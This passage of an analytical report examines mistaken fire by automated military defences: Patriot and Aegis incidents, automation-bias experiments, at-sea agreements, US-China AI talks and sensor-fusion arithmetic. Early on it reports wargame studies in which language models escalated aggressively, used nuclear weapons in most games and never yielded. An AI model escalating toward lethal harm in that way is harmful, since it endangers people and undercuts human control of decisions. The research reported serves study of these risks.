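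*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth, Anthony Corso and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the models simulated teams facing the same choices. The models' choices matched the experts' on much of the broad strategy but could be more aggressive in individual actions. Those choices hardly changed when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A commander who used such a model to predict an opponent might therefore get much the same answer whoever the opponent was.

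In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another, for a total of 329 turns. Nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give in. In 86% of the games, the simulation produced accidents, in which an action turned out more severe than the model had chosen. An opponent that saw only the action could not know that it was partly an accident, just as a government whose aircraft has been shot down by mistake cannot immediately know that it was a mistake.

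The results of 21 games are consistent with a true rate of nuclear use anywhere from about 77% to 99%. That rate applies only to three models, now several releases old, in a game built around nuclear threats. It doesn't estimate how often real crises would end in nuclear use, because no one dies in a game and players know it will end.

A game can reveal a path to war that its designers had not considered, as RAND's did. If researchers randomly assign players to different conditions, it can also show whether one change, such as replacing a drone with a crewed aircraft, makes them act differently. It cannot give the probability of an accidental war. None of the language-model experiments tested a defensive gun, but they are relevant to the next stage, when leaders ask an AI system how to respond after the gun has fired.

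### Agreements for encounters at sea

Governments can also make errors less likely to escalate by agreeing in advance how their forces will behave. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in May 1972, after years of collisions and mock attacks. It forbids ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's passing ships, and requires aircraft commanders to use the greatest caution when approaching them. The two navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review how it is working.

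The annual meeting may matter as much as the rules. Naval officers can discuss a dangerous encounter there without making it a public dispute between governments, and each side can learn what the other considers threatening.

The 2014 code for unplanned encounters at sea, which 21 Pacific navies accepted, is weaker because it is voluntary. It adds standard signals and radio phrases, which help crews who do not share a language. It covers navies but not coastguards, which are involved in many confrontations in the South China Sea. In 2014 and 2015, the United States and China agreed further non-binding rules of behaviour for their own ships and aircraft.

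None of these texts deals with weapons that fire by themselves, though some of their rules apply indirectly. For example, a captain who must not aim a gun at a passing ship must also keep the gun from aiming at it automatically. But a captain can follow every rule on signals and distance and still have a weapon in automatic mode, and the other ship has no way of knowing.

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed filling this gap with an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 one. It would set rules for how autonomous systems behave when they meet another country's forces. A simple rule, such as a minimum distance, would be easier to agree on than limits on software, because a navy can see whether the other side follows it without inspecting any code.

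American and Chinese leaders began to discuss AI more directly in 2026. After a summit in September, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

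The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). The closest thing to a written commitment is still the two governments' November 2024 statement that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it does not cover a ship's guns.

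Even if the two countries wrote Bessent's version down, it would leave unclear, like the Pentagon's talk of a human "in the loop", whether switching on an automatic gun is enough. The incident channel could be more useful in the short term if it reaches military commanders and they use it quickly. A government that has just fired by mistake could then say so before the other side decides what the shot meant.

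## Human supervision and other checks

A person watching an automatic weapon can stop a mistaken attack only by noticing the mistake before the weapon fires, or soon enough afterwards to abort the missile. Requiring human involvement does little if the person has too little time to notice the mistake and act. That time depends mostly on how far away the sensors first detect the object.

### How long a supervisor has

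The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying object from a ship's radar until it is fairly close. With heights in metres, the radar can see out to roughly

distance in km = 4.1 × (√antenna height + √object height).

An antenna 20 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at 9 metres when it is about 31 kilometres away. In this example, the radar needs ten seconds to confirm a track, the ship's interceptor averages 800 metres a second, and the crew wants to hit the missile 10 kilometres out, leaving time for a second shot. The last column below is for a drone too small to detect beyond 5 kilometres, which the ship shoots with a gun at 1 kilometre. The figures are illustrative.

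| | Subsonic missile | Supersonic missile | Slow drone | Small drone, seen late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 560 knots | 1,360 knots | 100 knots | 100 knots |
| First detected at | 31 km | 31 km | 31 km | 5 km |
| Time to reach the ship | 108 s | 44 s | 10 min | 97 s |
| Time left for deciding | 50 s | 7.5 s | 6 min 26 s | 67 s |

Fifty seconds is enough for a practised crew to deal with one missile by hand, as the Aegis sailors demonstrated to Scharre. If eight missiles arrive together, the crew has about six seconds for each. Against the supersonic missile, the operator can do little more than accept or veto what the computer recommends.

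The slow drone gives a supervisor time to call other ships, send a helicopter to look, or try jamming. But low speed helps only if somebody sees the drone early. The small drone is seen so late that it leaves barely more time than the subsonic missile does.

Detecting an attack earlier may therefore strengthen human control more than any rule about who fires the weapon. A radar on an aircraft circling above the ship at 3,000 metres could detect the same subsonic missile at almost 240 kilometres, nearly 14 minutes before impact.

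### What Patriot crews did with the time

After the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded at the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached the psychologist John Hawley, who recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the shootdowns did not surprise him. In 1992 he had written a paper on the dangers of automated air defence, and an Army investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

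In his account, automation turns an operator into a monitor, and people are poor monitors who lose track of the situation when nothing happens for hours and take longer to step back in when something does. A long run of correct results also makes checking seem pointless. The Army made these problems worse after the 1991 Gulf War by staffing its Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and training them less.

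Patriot's design did little to help its crews. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among ordinary aircraft, where objects are much easier to misidentify. In automatic mode, operators also had few points at which they could influence an engagement without stopping it.

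Hawley had argued this case for years before the accidents, so he might be inclined to see them as proof. But the Army's own board of inquiry also criticised training that consisted of "rote drills".

Commanders added a check after the Tornado was shot down. Batteries could stay in automatic mode, but their launchers went to standby so that nobody could fire without a further check. Ten days later, when radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers back to ready. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The order led to a launch, and the interceptor, searching with its own seeker for a missile that did not exist, found Lieutenant White's F/A-18 instead and killed him.

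The check failed because a single order both made the launchers available and removed the last barrier to firing. An Aegis ship in its fully automatic mode has a similar weakness, because turning the firing key lets the computer shoot. The purpose of a firing key is harder to mistake, however. A safer arrangement would require a separate step used only to order firing.

The Army has since accepted that Patriot can be wrong and teaches crews to question the system's labels. But as of 2017, Hawley thought that the training was still too short and that soldiers moved on before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred when tests departed from their scripts.

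### Too much trust and too little

Patriot crews showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. CSET divides it into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. A crew that relies on its radar to detect low-flying drones and stops looking out of the window risks an error of omission.

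In November 2024, CSET published a comparison of Patriot and Aegis, which it chose because the two systems have similar capabilities but the Army and the Navy used them very differently. Army doctrine and training encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, and they could do this manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. The Navy's method did not prevent the *Vincennes* from shooting down Iran Air 655, even though the ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing. CSET concludes that neither approach is fail-safe. A month after the comparison was published, the captain of the *Gettysburg* ordered missiles fired at two American jets.

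A few accidents cannot show which service was safer, especially because Patriot and Aegis faced different threats. But they do suggest that moving authority from the machine to the crew partly replaces one kind of error with another.

Experiments can measure these tendencies in more people, although under much gentler conditions. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to use the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether it was right. People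 who knew a little about AI were the most prone to trust it too much, while the trust of those who knew the most was better calibrated.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). On the easier pictures, the cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the figures were about 8% and 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between them.

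The same paper reports that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the civilians in 45.1%. Much of this apparent distrust is probably an artefact. Each person had five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so 702 civilians should have had about 1,560 such trials. The paper counts 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

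The cadets' lower rate of over-trust is encouraging but hard to apply to a watch officer. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, while a real weapon is nearly always right. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people over-trust automation more when it is consistently accurate. The participants also made their own judgment before seeing the AI's, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait saw the label "missile" first. Nobody has shown that the cadets' training caused their lower rate of over-trust. They took the test three years after the civilians did and were better at identifying the aircraft even in practice rounds.

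Operators could be required to classify a track before the screen shows them the computer's label. This would add a few seconds, which a crew watching a slow drone has time for. The experiment did not test this change, because no group saw the advice first. But a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people verify the output themselves, and that poor explanations could increase misplaced trust.

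Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) examines an earlier stage, when the military buys and develops its software. Its cases include the *Vincennes*, the Patriot shootdowns and the destroyer *John McCain*, which collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the *McCain*'s crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. ARI similarly argues that the conditions for useful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Patriot's all-or-nothing mode supports that view, though the Army could still have trained its crews much better.

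### When AI outruns the people who approve it

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled military decisions, because AI also leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The war with Iran had given them reason to worry. Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command reportedly used an AI system called Maven to give commanders information within minutes, when it used to take hours or days.

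On 28 February 2026, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary military assessment that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a base. The school had also been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. The two explanations overlap, because a reviewer with a few more hours might have noticed that the maps were out of date.

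Supporters of AI targeting value its speed. Retired general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that AI should help select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, distinguished AI that supports the "kill chain" from AI that controls it.

For planned strikes, the critics have the better argument. The school was not moving, and Central Command could have spent another day checking it. A ship's crew cannot extend the time it has before a missile hits, and slower defences can lead to lost ships and deaths. The *Stark* lost 37 sailors with its gun on standby. Hawley criticises Patriot but thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and he warns that operators who trust it too little could be overwhelmed.

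The slow drone case is more like the school case than the missile case, because six minutes are available. A defence that fires within ten seconds loses most of its chance to find a mistake, and gains little unless more drones are coming.

### A second sensor

In the earlier example, the alarm went off for 99% of attacks and 2% of harmless tracks. Only 1 track in 1,000 was hostile, so an alarm meant a 4.7% chance of attack. The system could instead use a second sensor of equal quality, with errors independent of the first one's, and fire only if both give the alarm.

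Both sensors detect an attack with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%. Both are wrong about a harmless track with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Among 100,000 tracks, that makes 98 real double alarms and 40 false ones, and the chance that a double alarm is real is

98 / (98 + 40) = 71%.

The rule misses about two attacks in 100 instead of one. If a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a mistaken shot, the total harm still falls from 2,098 units to about 239.

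Nearly all of the improvement depends on independence. Suppose that some share of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also fools the second:

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| One in ten | 29% |
| Half | 9% |
| All | 5% |

Two Patriot batteries with the same radar and software are close to the bottom row, as are two different radars if an opponent's decoy fools both. Pairing a radar with an infrared camera works better, because rain clutter does not look like a hot engine in infrared. A missing IFF reply adds no new evidence if the software already used it to produce the alarm, as it had with the Tornado. A lookout with binoculars is a second sensor, unlike an operator who reads the computer's label from a screen.

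A strict two-sensor rule can miss attacks because the second sensor may not work in all conditions. If cloud blinds the camera a fifth of the time, requiring both alarms catches only 78% of attacks, and the total harm rises to about 2,190 units, slightly worse than relying on the radar alone. The weapon therefore needs to distinguish a blocked view from a clear view with no target in it. Even when both sensors work, the target may need to come closer before the second one can detect it, which uses up some of the fifty seconds.

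### When the data conflict

If both sensors are working and only one gives the alarm, the chance of an attack is about 1 in 2,000. That is far below the earlier formula's 1% threshold for firing, so the safe default is for the machine to hold fire and alert the operator. This would prevent shots at false tracks like the one that led to White's death, as long as the same interference did not affect the second sensor.

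But the default should change with the threat. If 1 track in 10 is hostile, as might happen during a large attack, the same disagreement means a 5% chance of attack, and the formula favours firing. An opponent can also exploit a fixed default by deliberately making the sensors disagree, for instance by hiding a missile from one of them. A captain who expects this might let a last-ditch gun fire on one alarm while the long-range missiles wait for two.

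### Finding faults before they matter

An alignment test would probably have exposed the fault in the radar that tracked flight 752. Airliners broadcast their positions, so a crew can compare those broadcasts with the radar picture. If every aircraft appears 105 degrees away from its reported position, the radar is almost certainly misaligned. If only one does, its receiver may be faulty or spoofed. The test takes a mobile battery a few minutes after each move, during which the battery protects nobody, and it requires switching on the radar, which can reveal the battery's new position.

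IFF needs testing on both the ship's interrogator and the aircraft's transponder. A ship can query a friendly aircraft whose identity it already knows, and an aircrew can ask for a check before flying home. These checks could have shown the *Gettysburg*'s watch that the ship's IFF was unreliable. They give less protection if a transponder fails later in the flight.

Trials with false inputs test the people as well as the equipment. Instructors can give a crew a false missile track, a friendly aircraft with no IFF or a map rotated by 120 degrees, and see who notices. Hawley wants crews to train on such "tough cases" because routine drills make people as brittle as the software. Airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, both to test screeners and to keep them alert. On a ship at sea, though, a false track could distract the crew from a real one, or someone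 could fire at it. Crews that see too many false tracks may also start to doubt the real ones.

Trials cannot rule out rare errors. If a weapon makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it wrongly fires in fewer than one in a million encounters, they would need about three million trials without a mistake. Simulators can run that many, but only in situations that someone thought to include.

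### Limits on where, when and how the weapon responds

The longer a weapon stays in automatic mode, the more likely it is that something harmless will match its settings. Suppose this happens once in 500 hours on average. If the captain turns on automatic mode for ten minutes, the chance of a mistake is 1 in 3,000. Over 30 days, it is 76%. A time limit also forces someone to review the settings, which would have helped in the example where the ship's crew had not heard that the air route had reopened. But an attack may come just after the limit expires.

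Blocking a gun from firing in certain directions protects friendly forces whose positions the crew knows. If the *Jarrett* had blocked its gun from firing towards the *Missouri*, it could not have fired the burst that hit the battleship. But a blocked sector of 30 degrees is a twelfth of the horizon, and an attacker who comes from there will meet no automatic fire. Ships sailing together also change position, so somebody has to keep the sector up to date.

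Allowing automatic mode only under a declared threat makes each alarm more likely to be correct, because a larger share of tracks is likely to be hostile. If 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, most alarms are false, but if 1 in 10 is, the same alarm is right 85% of the time. Galluch's preference for keeping doctrine tested but switched off until he expected a fight follows this logic. The restriction would prevent many peacetime errors, but it would slow the response to the first shot of a war or to an attack like the one on the *Stark*, which came when no threat had been declared.

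Warnings and non-destructive responses prevent a different error, doing permanent harm on weak evidence. A ship can turn, launch chaff or jam a missile's seeker without necessarily killing anyone if the track turns out to be an airliner. A crew with six minutes can try these responses in order, but a crew with fifty seconds should start them while still deciding whether to fire, because waiting to see each result would leave no time for the interceptor. These responses also carry risks, since jamming can disrupt civil navigation and chaff attracted the *Jarrett*'s gun.

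### Which checks a commander can order

Since supplemental measures cannot limit unit self-defence under the instruction that the Department of Defense released, a check is easiest to defend if it limits what the machine may do by itself and leaves the captain free to fire. The captain can impose nearly all of these checks through the weapon's settings. Orders from above need more care:

| Check | How a superior could order it | What would keep unit self-defence intact |
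|---|---|---|
| Alignment and IFF tests | Standing procedure | Skipping the test when under attack |
| Two alarms before automatic fire | Required setting | Captain may fire on one alarm |
| Limits on direction and time | Supplemental measure or setting | Captain may lift them |
| Automatic mode only under a declared threat | Supplemental measure | Captain may switch it on if an attack seems imminent |
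| Warning first | Already in the standing rules | "When time and circumstances permit" |
| Hold fire when data conflict | Default setting | Applies to the machine, not the captain |
| Trials with false inputs | Training order | A second crew or ship on watch |
| Headquarters approves every shot | Fire control order | An exception for self-defence |

This reading of the rules is an inference, because the released text does not discuss automatic modes. One objection is that self-defence covers "all necessary means available", so a superior who forbids automatic fire takes away one of them. This objection is weak for a slow drone, since the captain can fire manually, but strong for a supersonic missile, because the right to fire manually is little use with only seven seconds to act. The exceptions in the table matter most for supersonic missiles, and they work only if the captain can change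 the setting in a second or two.

CSET's list of Army and Navy controls includes "self-defense engagement criteria", which commanders develop for a particular theatre. Superiors evidently shape how units judge an attack, though they may not take away the right to respond to one. Directive 3000.09's standard of appropriate human judgement is consistent with this, since it allows either manual approval or settings chosen in advance.

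It is less clear whether a captain who blocks part of a gun's arc must report this to the secretary as a restriction on approved rules. The captain probably does not have to, because the block limits what the gun does and not what the crew may do.

The last row of the table has a precedent. After White's death, according to Hawley, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to engage anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This would certainly have reduced mistaken shots, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. The order is hard to reconcile with the wording of the 2005 rules, although the Air Force might have argued that the batteries were defending a region and not only themselves. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how much the restriction would have weakened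 missile defence.
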